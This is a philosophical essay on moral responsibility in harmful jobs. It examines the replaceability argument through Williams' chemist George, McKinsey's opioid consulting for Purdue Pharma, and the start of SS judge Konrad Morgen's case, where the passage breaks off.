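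Many jobs fail this test. A wheat speculator, for example, will make different trades than her replacement would, so she harms some people who would otherwise have been fine. MacAskill allows that her job can still be the better choice if the harm is a side effect she does not intend. If she does less damage than her replacement would, she is like someone who diverts a runaway train towards fewer people. If she does as much or more, her donations must do much more good than she does harm.

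George would have trouble with both conditions. If he worked on the same project as the zealous chemist, only more slowly, perhaps everyone the weapon threatens would be a little safer. But two chemists rarely make the same discoveries, and George's might be the ones that kill people. Nor can he easily describe the harm as a side effect, as carbon dioxide is of selling fuel, because chemical weapons are meant to kill people.

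MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George. But he thinks many people choosing a career have no deep commitment against working in oil or finance, and that such a commitment can rest on a mistake. If a campaigner hates oil companies only because they damage the climate, and she could do more for the climate by working for one and giving her pay away, her deeper commitment to the climate is a reason to work there. Friedrich Engels hated his job in a capitalist firm but used the money to support Marx, and MacAskill thinks he showed more integrity than he would have by refusing to work there. This is a fair reply to Williams, but it depends heavily on the prediction that the campaigner would achieve little by staying out of the industry.

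### How often someone else would do it

MacAskill supports that prediction by pointing out that lucrative jobs attract more applicants than there are posts. He also says that controversial jobs are often lucrative because fewer people want them, so employers have to pay more. These two remarks are in tension. If employers have to pay more because some people refuse, those people are already having an effect, since employers usually hire fewer people when wages rise.

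According to O'Keeffe-O'Dononvan (2014), in *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, the effect of taking a job varies considerably between industries, partly because of two elasticities. The elasticity of labour supply, S, is the percentage rise in the number of people willing to do a job when pay rises by one per cent. The elasticity of demand, D, is the percentage fall in the number of posts employers want to fill when pay rises by one per cent.

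A simple model connects them. Suppose that a field employs L chemists and one of them withdraws. At the old rate of pay, employers are now one person short, so they raise pay by some small proportion, p. The rise attracts S × L × p new people and leads employers to give up D × L × p posts. Together, these two effects have to close the gap of one person:

S × L × p + D × L × p = 1

It follows that L × p = 1/(S + D), so the number of posts that employers give up is:

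D × L × p = D/(S + D)

If D and S are both 1, each refusal reduces employment by half a post on average, so two refusals remove one job. If employers care less about cost and many other people are ready to do the work, so that D is 0.5 and S is 3, each refusal removes 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14 of a post, and removing one job takes seven refusals. The older chemist is exactly right only in extreme cases, for example if D is zero because the government wants forty chemists in the laboratory whatever they cost. A laboratory with a fixed salary budget has a D of 1, because when each chemist costs one per cent more, it can afford about one per cent fewer.

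The model assumes that pay adjusts, but sometimes it does not. When a laboratory pays a fixed salary, such as a government one, one refusal changes nothing if good applicants are waiting, but leaves a post empty if the laboratory cannot find enough staff.

Workers also differ in skill and zeal. The harm George adds by taking the job is the harm his work does minus the harm his replacement would have done, allowing for the chance that nobody replaces him. In the table, the harm from George's work is 1, and a minus sign means that he reduces the total harm by taking the job.

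| Market | Replacement just as effective | Replacement 25% more effective | Replacement 20% less effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of posts (D = 0) | 0 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| D = 0.5, S = 3 | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.31 |
| D = 1, S = 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

The case for accepting is strongest in the situation the older chemist describes, where the number of posts is fixed and the rival would be more effective. If the elasticities of labour demand (D) and supply (S) were both 1, George would make things worse by taking the job, even with the same rival. Differences in skill also usually count against accepting, because employers tend to offer a post to the strongest candidate first. The person who refuses is therefore often better at the work than her replacement.

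It is also unclear whom George would be replacing. Benjamin Todd, another founder of 80,000 Hours, criticised the simple comparison between a worker and her replacement in his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), because one replacement sets off a chain of others. If George takes the post, the zealous chemist may well find a job in a different weapons laboratory, where he will take somebody else's place. The chain ends with a person who leaves the field, or never enters it, because jobs there have become slightly harder to get. That person is unlikely to be a zealot, so George should probably compare himself with a half-hearted chemist who could easily do something else, unless the zealous chemist has no other laboratory to go to.

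Williams can stipulate that the older chemist knows what will happen if George refuses, but real candidates have to guess. The person who tells them that someone else will do the job is often trying to persuade them to take it.

### 80,000 Hours changes its advice

80,000 Hours at first used replaceability as a partial defence of harmful jobs. Its early article *The replaceability effect* assumes for the sake of argument that investment banking is harmful and considers whether an altruist may still become a banker. The reasons in favour are that plenty of others would take the job, he probably cares more about ethics than they do, and he will give away half his pay. The article accepts that taking the job still does some harm, but it largely dismisses the worry that he would make banking look respectable, because hardly anyone is influential enough for their choice of job to sway others.

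In 2015 Todd retreated from this position in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He still thought a worker's true effect is smaller than what she does directly, but said nobody knows how much smaller. An employer may find no one else at the same salary, the top candidate may be much better than the next, and the replacement leaves some other job undone. If the true effect is half the direct one, Todd wrote, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". He apologised for sometimes presenting a misleadingly simple view, on which a worker's direct effect is typically close to nothing. He mainly regretted that people might have turned down useful jobs because of it.

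Todd kept part of the argument. If a banker gives away 30 per cent of her income, almost nobody who might have taken her post would have done the same, so her donations are not replaceable even if her work partly is.

80,000 Hours became more cautious still in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, first published in 2017. It advises people to avoid careers that do serious direct harm in the vast majority of cases, even if the benefits seem greater. It thinks this is good advice even for someone who cares only about consequences and expects that someone else would otherwise take the job. She may damage her reputation and her character. She may also make the job more acceptable to people who will not give their pay away, a worry the early article had dismissed. She is likely to overestimate the good she will do, particularly if she gains from the job herself, and there is often a similar job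 that does no serious harm.

The article allows exceptions, such as Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis but saved 1,200 of his Jewish workers and deliberately produced less than he could have. As a rough guide, it suggests that benefits can outweigh a serious harm when they are about 100 times greater, though it says the figure could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 depending on one's moral views. It estimates that a financier who earns $200,000 and gives away $50,000 may do over 50 times more good than harm, but it also considers whether she deceives or exploits anyone. It lists weapons development among the jobs that are probably too harmful, although it describes the list as guesses.

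This advice does not help George much, as he wants the salary for his family and does not plan to give it away. But the indirect effects that 80,000 Hours relies on may be weak in his case. Glover had already listed several of them. A scientist who refuses on principle may slightly improve the moral climate among his colleagues, and he can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and quietly works as slowly as he dares, the habit of deceit may spread to the rest of his life. Yet Glover admits that these effects may not be enough if the scientist has little influence, a large family and almost no other prospects, which is close to George's situation.

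### The killer who would be replaced

Glover observes that if "someone else will do it" were a good defence, a hired killer or an overseer of the gas chambers could use it, because someone would always take these jobs. To keep his argument from going this far, MacAskill separates controversial careers, such as working for an oil or arms company, from what he calls reprehensible ones, such as being a hit man, a concentration camp guard, a drug dealer or a child trafficker. He says the moral reasons against reprehensible careers are typically much stronger. He adds that a morally sensitive person would probably be unable to do such work, and would put others off philanthropy if she did.

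*If you want to do the most good*, an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post criticising MacAskill, mainly argues that replaceability by itself sets no limit on the harm it can justify. Pablo Escobar, the Colombian drug lord, built houses and schools and probably thought of himself as a good man. MacAskill's remarks about sensitivity and reputation do not rule him out. Some other principle has to separate the drug dealer from the banker, and MacAskill does not fully explain what it is.

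Suppose a gang wants a shopkeeper dead. If one killer declines the contract, the gang will hire another, who will shoot the shopkeeper at the same hour. The first killer accepts and gives his fee to a malaria charity. He is also the better shot, so the shopkeeper suffers less than he would have. The job therefore meets MacAskill's requirement that it be in the interests of everyone it supposedly harms, but the killer is still a murderer.

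MacAskill would say that contract killing is reprehensible and that his condition applies to less serious cases. But this concedes that we can wrong a person without leaving him worse off than he would otherwise have been. If that is true of the shopkeeper, it may also be true, to a much smaller degree, of the people Sophie's company harms, and what they would prefer is then only part of the question. Jim's case is different because the person he kills belongs to the group he is trying to save. Before anyone chooses who will die, each villager has nineteen chances in twenty of surviving if Jim accepts and none if he refuses. The villagers are also all asking Jim to accept, whereas the shopkeeper made no such request of the killer.

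In a comment on the blog post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggests that reprehensible careers involve acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of rights, and that replaceability matters only in other careers. A banker who obeys the law may indirectly contribute to harm without violating anyone's rights. This is a better rule than MacAskill's list, but it is hard to apply to large organisations. Irmgard Furchner's typing at Stutthof violated nobody's rights on its own, but a rule that classed her job with banking would be a bad one. The blog's author makes a similar objection with ten hit men who each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill on its own. Parfit's idea of a wrong set of acts would cover the hit men, and Furchner's case seems to need something similar.

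George's laboratory is a borderline case. Cholbi, in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, counts developing ever more lethal agents of microbial warfare as an unethical job within a good career, like keeping the Mafia's accounts. MacAskill classes working for an arms company as controversial. If Cholbi is right, George and his rival should both refuse, whatever their commitments, for the same kind of reason the killer should.

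### Doing harm and failing to prevent it

The usual explanation for why the killer's defence fails is that the reason not to harm someone is stronger than the reason to stop other people from harming him. George would be doing the research himself if he accepted, whereas by refusing he would be failing to prevent another man from doing it. His work would help cause whatever weapon the laboratory makes, as the tools in Gardner's example helped a burglar who could have managed without them. This gives him a reason to refuse even if the weapon would exist either way.

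Glover is sceptical of the distinction. If we leave the other villagers aside, it implies that Jim would do something much worse by shooting a particular man than by refusing in the knowledge that a soldier will shoot the same man. The man himself seems to gain nothing from Jim's restraint. But if we reject the distinction completely, we have to say that the killer did nothing worse by accepting the contract than he would have by declining it, which is harder to believe.

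Most people who accept the distinction also accept limits to it. If nineteen people would die because someone refused, the stronger reason can be outweighed. MacAskill thinks that an airman should not bomb a target if he would kill 100 civilians as a side effect and save only 101 others, but he would allow it for a large enough benefit. Slowing a weapons programme somewhat is probably not a large enough benefit to justify George in joining it, even if the older chemist has described the rival correctly.

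### The next man's excuse

The rival can use George's defence too, and so can whoever would replace the rival. Thompson thought this chain of excuses could leave nobody responsible. But each chemist's excuse depends on some of the others being willing to do the same wrong, so nobody could use it if they were all unwilling.

Glover finds the question "what if everyone did the same?" less useful than it looks. The philosopher David Lyons argued that we have to describe an act fully before we generalise it. If all chemists worked on weapons, the result would be terrible. But if chemists took such posts only when someone equally qualified would otherwise take them, the same work would be done as if they had refused, which brings us back to the original argument. A cruder description avoids this problem but can give bad advice. For example, a country might conclude that it should disarm alone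 because it would be good if every country disarmed.

The test therefore does not show that George would make a difference by refusing, but the chain of excuses does show that his prediction cannot settle who is responsible afterwards. If the laboratory's gas kills people, a survivor can ask the chemist who developed it why he did so. If he answers that somebody else would have, he has described the other candidates without explaining why he was willing. The laboratory may already be full of chemists who took their jobs for this reason, since the older chemist recruiting George also dislikes the research.

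### When being replaceable matters

How much replaceability matters depends on why the work is objectionable. Someone whose only reason for turning down a job is to reduce a harm should care a great deal about whether she is replaceable, since her refusal may prevent only a fraction of the harm she would have contributed, or none of it. An accountant considering a job at an oil company may be in this position. She would not be deceiving anyone or violating anyone's rights, and her bookkeeping would contribute only indirectly to the damage. If many others would do the job equally well, she has only a weak reason to refuse it, which the needs of a sick child or the chance to make a useful donation might reasonably outweigh.

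The fact that someone else would do the job is a much weaker justification for a person whose work is itself a serious wrong, or who knowingly helps with one. The killer and the typist at Stutthof had a reason to refuse even if refusing would have saved nobody. To justify accepting, a person in their position needs to point to a large benefit, preferably for the people in danger, as Jim and Schindler could, and not just show that the job would have been filled anyway.

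The fact that someone else will do a job can also be a good reason not to take it. Cholbi describes Gina, a biochemist who could lobby for a drug that helps premature babies but would rather do basic research. Several of her classmates could do the lobbying, so she has no duty to do it herself. Her replaceability limits what other people can demand of her, and no one suffers because she relies on it. George would rely on his to justify helping to make weapons, which needs a stronger defence.

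If George accepts the job to slow the research down, he has to keep slowing it down. He will be under pressure from colleagues, deadlines and a family that depends on his next contract. If after five years he is producing as much as the zealous chemist would have, he can no longer justify the job on the grounds that the other man would have done more.

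## McKinsey and Purdue Pharma: carrying out a plan that others chose

Between 2004 and 2019, the management consulting firm McKinsey & Company worked on 75 projects in the United States for Purdue Pharma, which makes the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Unlike George's laboratory, which would have made weapons, Purdue sold a legal medicine for people in severe pain, although many people also abused it and some died. A consultant on one of these projects could say that Purdue had decided what to sell, and that she only helped to carry out its plan.

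### What the consultants did

The fullest public account is the statement of facts in the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2024) with McKinsey. No trial tested it, but McKinsey accepts it as true and has promised not to contradict it in any proceeding involving the federal government.

McKinsey's consultants knew about Purdue's past. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to falsely marketing OxyContin as less addictive than other painkillers, and three of Purdue's top executives also pleaded guilty. All three had offices near the conference room where McKinsey's staff worked. McKinsey kept Purdue as a client, and some of its later work was probably useful. In 2008 it drafted a safety plan for OxyContin that would have required certification for doctors, pharmacists and patients, which was stricter than the plan the drug industry later agreed with the US Food and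 Drug Administration (FDA). McKinsey also helped Purdue win approval for a pill that was harder to crush and inject.

Sales fell as soon as the new pill came out in August 2010. Purdue studied the decline and attributed much of it to fewer prescriptions for people who were abusing the drug. Prescriptions fell by 86 per cent among the doctors whom Purdue regarded as likely sources of abuse and had told its sales representatives not to visit.

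In May 2013 Purdue hired McKinsey to find ways to raise sales again. The consultants analysed prescriptions, interviewed staff and accompanied sales representatives on visits. One consultant noted that a pharmacist had a gun and was shaking, and added that "abuse is definitely a huge issue". In August the firm presented a plan for "Turbocharging the Sales Engine". McKinsey wanted the representatives to have less freedom to choose whom they visited and to concentrate on "High Value Prescribers", the doctors who would probably write the most extra prescriptions if visited. Some of these doctors were already prescribing 25 times as much OxyContin as comparable colleagues. McKinsey thought better targeting could bring in more than $100 million a year.

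The plan also dealt with pharmacies. After a settlement with the authorities, a large chain had begun to flag suspicious prescriptions, such as those for 120 pills or more and those from patients who paid in cash or lived far away. McKinsey told Purdue that the chain accounted for much of the recent fall in sales, and suggested exploring ways to post the drug to patients. In a later document, it added that such a service should check that patients and prescriptions were genuine.

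Purdue adopted several parts of the plan and paid $7.45 million for the work. According to the agreement, the visits led to unsafe and medically unnecessary prescriptions, and the pills were often used illegitimately. The agreement does not estimate how many people this harmed. West Hawaii Today's *McKinsey to pay $650 million in opioid settlement with Justice Department* (2024) places the advice in the context of an addiction epidemic that was killing hundreds of thousands of Americans.

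By late 2017 some health insurers were refusing to pay for OxyContin, and McKinsey looked for ways to keep them paying. It proposed that Purdue pay an insurer a rebate whenever someone it covered overdosed on OxyContin or became addicted to it. McKinsey suggested $7,000 for each such "event" on one slide, and estimated that the rebates might cost Purdue between $52.8 million and $123 million across its seven largest accounts. The consultants argued that this would "align incentives with payors to address the opioid crisis". They had a point, since Purdue would have lost money on each overdose, but the compensation would have gone to the insurer and not to the patient or the family. Another McKinsey proposal would have rewarded lower daily doses.

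Purdue did not adopt any of these proposals. The overdose rebate therefore harmed nobody, though it is more unpleasant to read about than the 2013 sales plan, which representatives carried out in doctors' offices across the country.

### The firm, the partner and the analyst

McKinsey has paid several times to resolve legal cases over this work. Its 2021 settlement with all 50 US states, Washington, D.C. and five territories came to $642.4 million. In December 2024 it agreed to pay the federal government another $650 million. Prosecutors charged its American company with conspiring with Purdue to aid and abet the misbranding of prescription drugs, which here meant selling them without valid prescriptions. They will drop the charge if McKinsey keeps to the agreement for five years. The Justice Department called this the first time a management consulting firm had faced criminal responsibility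 for advice that led to a client's crime.

On this charge, the principals were the people who supplied OxyContin on invalid prescriptions. Purdue helped them by promoting the drug to the doctors who wrote the prescriptions, and McKinsey agreed with Purdue to help them. McKinsey was two steps away from the crime, but prosecutors still thought they could hold it criminally liable.

Martin Elling was a senior partner who directed the team on about 30 of the Purdue projects and helped to win the 2013 project. In July 2018, after reading that a Purdue board member was being sued, he emailed another senior partner. The Justice Department's *Former Senior Partner at McKinsey & Company Sentenced* quotes the email, which suggested talking to the firm's risk committee about whether they should do anything besides "eliminating all our documents and emails". He deleted his Purdue files over the following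 weeks. In January 2025 he pleaded guilty to destroying records, and in May a judge sentenced him to six months in prison, a $40,000 fine and 1,000 hours of community service.

Elling went to prison for deleting evidence. The charge did not concern the advice to Purdue, so his conviction does not show that an individual consultant is responsible for what a client does with a plan. The firm is also liable for the deletions, although nobody at the top told him to make them, because he was acting within the scope of his job and partly for the firm's benefit. A company can therefore be guilty of an act that almost none of its employees knew about.

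So neither McKinsey's liability nor Elling's settles whether a junior analyst did wrong. The statement of facts refers to the consultants by number and does not give their ranks, but suppose one of them is 24 and has been at the firm for a year. In the autumn of 2013 her task is to rank doctors in a spreadsheet by how many more prescriptions they might write. She did not win the client, she has never met its board, and she will not delete anything. The firm has accepted responsibility for the conduct of its "owners, partners, consultants, and employees", but that is a promise about who will pay. Whether she did wrong depends on what she did and what she knew.

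### Execution, not policy

Her colleagues would probably offer the defence described in *Doing Their Jobs*, an essay in the left-wing American magazine *Current Affairs*. An anonymous former consultant told the magazine that people at McKinsey believe they "do execution, not policy". On this view, the client decides what to do and the firm helps the client do it better. The ethical questions are about how a consultant treats the client, and she is not responsible for what the client does to other people. This is one person's account of a large firm, and other consultants might describe it differently.

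Current Affairs gives another example, from McKinsey's work for the US immigration enforcement agency. In 2018, when some staff were upset about this work, the firm's managing partner, Kevin Sneader, assured them that it had never developed immigration policy. The New York Times reported that McKinsey's consultants had proposed spending less on detainees' food and medical care, which some of the agency's own officials found too harsh. The magazine suspects that Sneader believed what he said. If the client has already chosen the goal of faster and cheaper deportation, a proposal to cut the food budget can look like a technical matter.

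The defence largely misdescribes McKinsey's work for Purdue. In April 2012, McKinsey proposed a project to revive OxyContin's sales, a year before Purdue agreed to one. The Justice Department says that the firm saw part of its role as strengthening the executives who wanted more aggressive marketing. When Purdue's chief executive asked for examples of excessive caution, a McKinsey partner sent his colleagues a list of eight "categories of conservatism". Two senior partners and a consultant also presented the plan to members of the family that controlled Purdue, without the company's managers in the room, and one of the three reported "a ringing endorsement". Eichmann's men in Paris could get their own suggestions back as directives from Berlin, and a client may similarly choose a plan that its consultants wrote.

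The owners still made the decision. Four days before McKinsey sent its proposal, one of them had asked what the company was doing about the fall in sales, and Purdue was free to reject the firm's ideas, as it did in 2017. The defence is also true for the analyst, who carried out a plan she had no say in. But the line between policy and execution is a poor guide to who gets hurt. The policy of selling more OxyContin left open which doctors to target, and that choice, which looks like mere execution, determined which towns received more pills.

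McKinsey no longer relies on the distinction between choosing a plan and carrying it out. In a statement on the settlement, McKinsey (2024) apologised, said it should have appreciated the harm opioids were doing, and accepted that it "should not have undertaken sales and marketing work for Purdue Pharma". A firm that only carried out its clients' plans would have had no reason to consider the harm or whether to take the work.

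### The executioner of Paris

Charles-Henri Sanson came from a family of executioners and carried out death sentences himself. The Paris Review dates his appointment to 1778, when he was 39. He worked for Louis XVI until the French Revolution and then for the republic, which had him execute Louis XVI. As one faction after another took power, he put its defeated rivals to death, including people who had given him orders. People despised him at the start of the Revolution, but by the end of his life he was known as "The Great Sanson" and had a reputation for integrity.

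The philosopher Arthur Applbaum took up Sanson's case in a 1995 essay, which appears in a later collection as Applbaum (2010), *Professional Detachment*. He constructs an argument between Sanson and a critic named Mercier, which MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, *Session 26*, set out step by step. Mercier first accuses Sanson of killing people for money. Sanson answers that lawyers and doctors also work for money, and then gives three better arguments.

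The first is that his role is legitimate. If the law may put criminals to death, somebody has to do it, and it is inconsistent to approve of the punishment but condemn the man who carries it out. He acts in the citizens' name, so if he is to blame, they are too. Mercier replies that the law requires executions but does not require any particular person to become an executioner, so we can think the job necessary and still have doubts about someone who wants it.

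Sanson also argues that it is the court's business, not his, to decide who dies. If he carried out only the sentences he agreed with, he would be replacing the rule of law with his own opinions. Each killing would then be his personal choice, and he would be closer to an assassin than an executioner. Mercier replies that he is asking Sanson to refuse some orders, not to kill without them. Sanson answers that a person should judge a role as a whole before taking it on, and should not reopen the question with each new prisoner.

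Sanson's last argument is that without him the work would be done worse, because mobs would do the killing outside the law. Many citizens were ready to kill Robespierre, the leader who fell in 1794, but Sanson says that only he could *execute* him.

All three arguments have counterparts in consulting, but they are weaker there. Consulting is a legitimate profession, and the firm's other clients include hospitals and governments, but neither fact shows that any particular project is justified, just as the need for executions does not justify executing innocent people. A consultant who declines to judge her client's plans cannot appeal to the rule of law, because Purdue's sales target was a business decision, not a court's verdict.

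The argument that others would do worse is also weak here. If McKinsey had refused, Purdue could perhaps have hired another firm, which raises the question of replaceability that George faced. But while a skilled executioner helps the victim by making death quicker and more orderly, a skilled sales consultant sells more pills. The people who became addicted would have been better off with a less skilled rival.

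Sanson also sets himself a limit, saying that he is committed to public order and would resign if the state became so unstable that executions no longer served that purpose. It is doubtful that he kept to this limit during the Terror, since he went on working for whoever was in power. But he at least had a view of what his profession was for and when it would stop being worth doing. A consultant who relies on "execution, not policy" has no such point at which to stop.

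### What the new name leaves out

A person in Sanson's position may say that "killing" is the wrong word for what he does. Applbaum (1998), in *Are Lawyers Liars?*, calls this the argument of redescription. Some acts, such as checkmating an opponent, exist only because a practice has rules. The argument is that professional acts are like this too, so we can judge whether someone has performed them well or badly only by the rules of the profession. On this view, a lawyer who leads a jury to believe something she knows to be false is engaged in "zealous advocacy", not lying.

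Applbaum accepts that roles create new descriptions of what people do, but he denies that the old descriptions stop being true. The lawyer is advocating zealously, and she is also trying to make twelve people believe something false. Professional rules forbid American lawyers to be dishonest, but he points out that they define dishonesty narrowly. In a negotiation, for instance, a lawyer may misstate the sum her client would accept. He concludes that lawyers are not liars by their profession's definition but might still be liars in the ordinary sense.

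*Ethics for Adversaries* (Applbaum, 2000) compares two imaginary countries. In Badland, people lie to one another, poison one another and refuse to pay their debts, all for their own advantage. In Roland, people do the same things, but on behalf of clients, and they are proud of their loyalty. The victims are no better off in Roland. The professional's promise to serve her client does not excuse her, because a promise to wrong someone has no moral force, whether it comes from a contract killer or from what Applbaum calls a "contract liar".

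McKinsey's documents often redescribed people and harms in business language. A person who overdosed was an "event", the doctors who prescribed most were "High Value Prescribers", and pharmacies' efforts to stop illegal sales were a "retail access" problem. None of these terms is exactly false. Some patients in real pain did have trouble getting their pills, and "access" describes their problem fairly. But it also covers an addict paying cash with a prescription from a crooked clinic, and a consultant who uses the word all day may stop noticing that she is talking about both. Sanson did not have this difficulty, because he killed people face to face on a scaffold. Applbaum thinks this is one reason Sanson differs from Eichmann.

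Restoring the plain description does not prove that an act was wrong, however. "He killed a man" is true of a murderer and of a policeman who shoots a gunman dead to save a child. Applbaum's argument shows that professionals have to justify the harm under its ordinary name, which some of them can do.

### The defence lawyer

Role morality is most convincing in the case of a lawyer who defends a man she believes to be a burglar. She points out gaps in the evidence and casts doubt on a witness she thinks is telling the truth. If she succeeds, he may burgle someone else. Most people still think she is allowed to do this, and many think she ought to.

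Several features of a defence lawyer's position explain why. The prosecution has its own lawyer, usually with more money and the support of the police. A judge or jury decides the case after hearing both sides. The accused has a right to a defence, which would mean little if lawyers turned away everyone who seemed guilty. Professional rules also forbid her to bribe the judge or threaten the witness. And her client is answering for something that has already happened. If she advised him on which houses to burgle next, she would be his accomplice.

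Even a lawyer's permission to be partisan does not cover everything that might help the client. A contributor to the website AskPhilosophers notes that the opposing side, ideally at least, has its own lawyer, but innocent third parties do not. The contributor's examples are an elderly witness whom the lawyer "destroys" on the stand and a rape victim whose character the lawyer attacks without evidence. The contest between the two sides is supposed to justify the lawyer's partisanship, but these people are not part of it.

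Almost everyone whom the OxyContin plan put at risk, including patients and people who would buy the pills on the street, had nobody to speak for them when McKinsey met Purdue's owners. No judge heard from an opposing consultant before deciding. Purdue had no right to a better sales plan, and would have lost only money without one. The advice was also about the future, which makes the consultants more like the lawyer who picks out houses than the one in court.

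The consultants could answer that a system of checks exists. The FDA approves the drug, doctors decide who needs it, pharmacists look at the prescriptions, and the police deal with criminals. The consultant's part is to sell, and the others will correct her if she sells too hard. Applbaum calls this a division of moral labour, and says that anyone who relies on it must show that the system produces a good result and that this result gives her a reason to behave as she does.

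McKinsey's team had good evidence that the system was not working. They knew about "pill mills", practices that sold prescriptions under the cover of medicine. On 12 August 2013 one of them circulated a Los Angeles Times article reporting that Purdue had a list of hundreds of suspect doctors and had done little to alert the authorities. Eight days later, the firm presented its plan to turbocharge sales. By then a McKinsey partner had complained to Purdue's leaders about the company lawyer who knew most about the abuse of the drug, because the lawyer kept pointing out mistakes in the consultants' data.

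The proposal to send pills by post weakens this defence more than the sales targets do, because it would have bypassed the pharmacies, which were one of the checks and had finally begun to work. A defence lawyer may rely on the judge to correct for her bias, but not if she also helps her client avoid the judge.

McKinsey was also working for the FDA, one of the other checks, and from 2014 to 2017 it assessed the agency's system for monitoring drug safety. In January 2018, a consultant who had helped lead that project was at Purdue's headquarters, advising on how to cut costs. McKinsey did not tell the FDA that any of its people had worked for Purdue around the same time. It says the two jobs were not sensitive enough to conflict.

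### A shared culture

If being a consultant does not justify the sales plan, the people who wrote it need some other defence. It is less clear whether a colleague who spent 2013 advising an airline is also complicit. One argument that she is rests on the claim that employees who share a corporate culture support one another's acts. A firm's habits last only as long as its people keep them up. If she admires colleagues for pleasing a difficult client and never asks what the client wanted, she helps to make it normal to please clients without questioning their aims, and the Purdue team could work as it did because this was normal.

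The emails show this culture from the inside. When the FDA approved a new label for OxyContin, one consultant wrote to another, "[w]e did it." When the agency later announced changes to the labelling of opioids, a consultant wondered, with a smiley face, whether the heaviest prescribers had noticed. A senior partner replaced the word "energize" in the sales plan because it reminded him of a television fitness instructor. By 2017 colleagues were warning one another by text message not to leave a trail of emails. These exchanges did not themselves supply anyone with opioids, but a new member of the team would have learned from them which jokes were welcome and, probably, which questions were not. Elling, who later deleted his files, was in charge of training and leadership development for the firm's consultants worldwide.

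The German courts reasoned similarly about Irmgard Furchner's psychological help to the commandant of Stutthof, and the objection to that finding applies here. It is hard to believe that the Purdue team would have hesitated if the airline consultant had held higher principles, since most of them had never met her. The argument is fairly strong for people who read the emails and replied cheerfully. It weakens with distance, and colleagues at a firm in more than 65 countries are usually far removed from one another. If it had the same force for everybody, it would condemn every employee equally, which was Michael Skerker's complaint about Kutz.

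In one respect, though, it is fairer than Seumas Miller's account, which does not clear even a board member who votes against a bad policy. An employee accused of supporting a culture can answer by showing that she did not. The staff who objected to the immigration work in 2018 made their firm's habits a little harder to keep up, even though they stayed.

Prosecutors also seem to have thought culture mattered. The agreement requires McKinsey to consider ethics when it recruits, to take compliance into account in performance reviews, and to design its pay so that nobody profits from tolerating crimes. Partners decide all of these things. An analyst takes part in the culture but did not write the bonus scheme, so it would be unfair to blame her for it as much as the people who did.

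### What an easy exit changes

Current Affairs advises people at McKinsey to quit. It gives the same advice to anyone whose work does more harm than good and who is "privileged enough for it to be a choice", which it says is true of most consultants and corporate lawyers.

McKinsey recruits from the world's most selective universities, and the 24-year-old analyst could probably find another good job within months, so she cannot easily say that she had no real choice. Furchner was younger, had less education and lived under a wartime dictatorship, yet the court held that she should have left. Some analysts have less freedom to leave than their salaries suggest, for example if they have large debts or a visa that depends on the employer. Even they could usually ask for a different project, which is a much smaller step than resigning.

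But being able to leave only removes one excuse for staying; it does not make staying wrong. The analyst has a far stronger case than Furchner that it wasn't, because Furchner could see and smell what her employer was doing. OxyContin was legal, the FDA had approved its new label that April, and many of the doctors on the spreadsheet were honest people treating cancer and chronic pain. In Germany she might try to rely on the doctrine of neutral professional acts, since a large part of Purdue's business was lawful. The difficulty would be that she ranked all the doctors together, and the most attention went to those who prescribed the most, whether they were pain specialists or criminals.

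She also knew enough to be worried, if she read what the team was sending round. She could have asked how anyone had checked that the doctors at the top were honest. It was a practical question, because McKinsey had used the same commercial prescription data in an earlier project for Purdue to find where people were abusing OxyContin. Purdue shelved that project in March 2012, and the data was then used to find customers.

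One consultant did something like this in January 2014, telling Purdue that the list of doctors to visit still included some who were off limits because of suspected abuse. This was useful and possibly kept a few pills off the street, but it also made the plan run better. A consultant who corrects the list and goes on ranking doctors has accepted that the rest of the work is fine.

The analyst, then, seems to have owed more than good work but less than the magazine demands. She should have asked the question and, if the answer was poor, asked to move. Someone else would have finished the spreadsheet, but that is a weak reply from a person who knows she is helping with serious harm and can stop without giving up much. It is harder to insist that she should have left McKinsey in 2013, when she had seen one bad project and might reasonably have thought it an exception. The case for leaving was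 stronger for the partners, who had known the client since 2004, had more money and influence, and could have ended the work rather than just leaving it.

Someone applying to McKinsey now knows this history, and knows that the firm has apologised, stopped its opioid work and changed how it chooses clients. She has good reason to ask at the interview what would happen if she refused a project, and to notice whether the interviewer has an answer.

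The analyst of 2013 may also still owe something. She knows who asked for the rankings and what people said when the newspaper article circulated, and she can keep her files and tell investigators the truth, which Elling did not do. The federal agreement made McKinsey forfeit $93.5 million, all that Purdue had paid it in fifteen years. If she has come to think the work was wrong, she could give up her bonus too.

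## Konrad Morgen: the judge who stayed in the SS

Konrad Morgen was a judge who prosecuted members of the SS. In 1943 he discovered that his own organisation was murdering Jews in gas chambers, and he stayed in it until the end of the war. He defended himself by saying that he had used his position against the criminals around him, not that his part was small or that he had only obeyed.

His case tests the lesser-evil argument, the claim that staying in a bad organisation is right because leaving would make things worse.

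### A court inside the SS

Himmler set up a separate SS judiciary in October 1939 to try soldiers of the Waffen-SS, its combat force, for breaches of military law. Pauer-Studer thinks he probably wanted to protect them from the army's courts, which might have prosecuted them for war crimes in Poland. The SS judges applied German military law and the ordinary penal code of 1871, but they had to belong to the SS, and Himmler was the highest judicial authority.

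Morgen had wanted to be a judge in the ordinary courts, but he quarrelled with his superiors in his first post and applied to the SS instead. From January 1941 he worked in Kraków, in occupied Poland, where he tried to charge senior SS officers with corruption. In March 1942 he asked for a transfer because he thought any judge there would eventually become jaded and risk losing his sense of justice. Two months later Himmler, annoyed by his investigations, demoted him to private, and in December Morgen went to the Eastern Front. Himmler recalled him in May 1943 to investigate a corruption case at the Buchenwald concentration camp.

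Morgen moved on from embezzlement to "illegal killings", meaning killings that nobody had ordered through the proper channels. In the autumn of 1943 he inspected Auschwitz and learned of the extermination programme. He said after the war that his first thought had been to flee to Switzerland, but that he gave up the idea because he feared the consequences.

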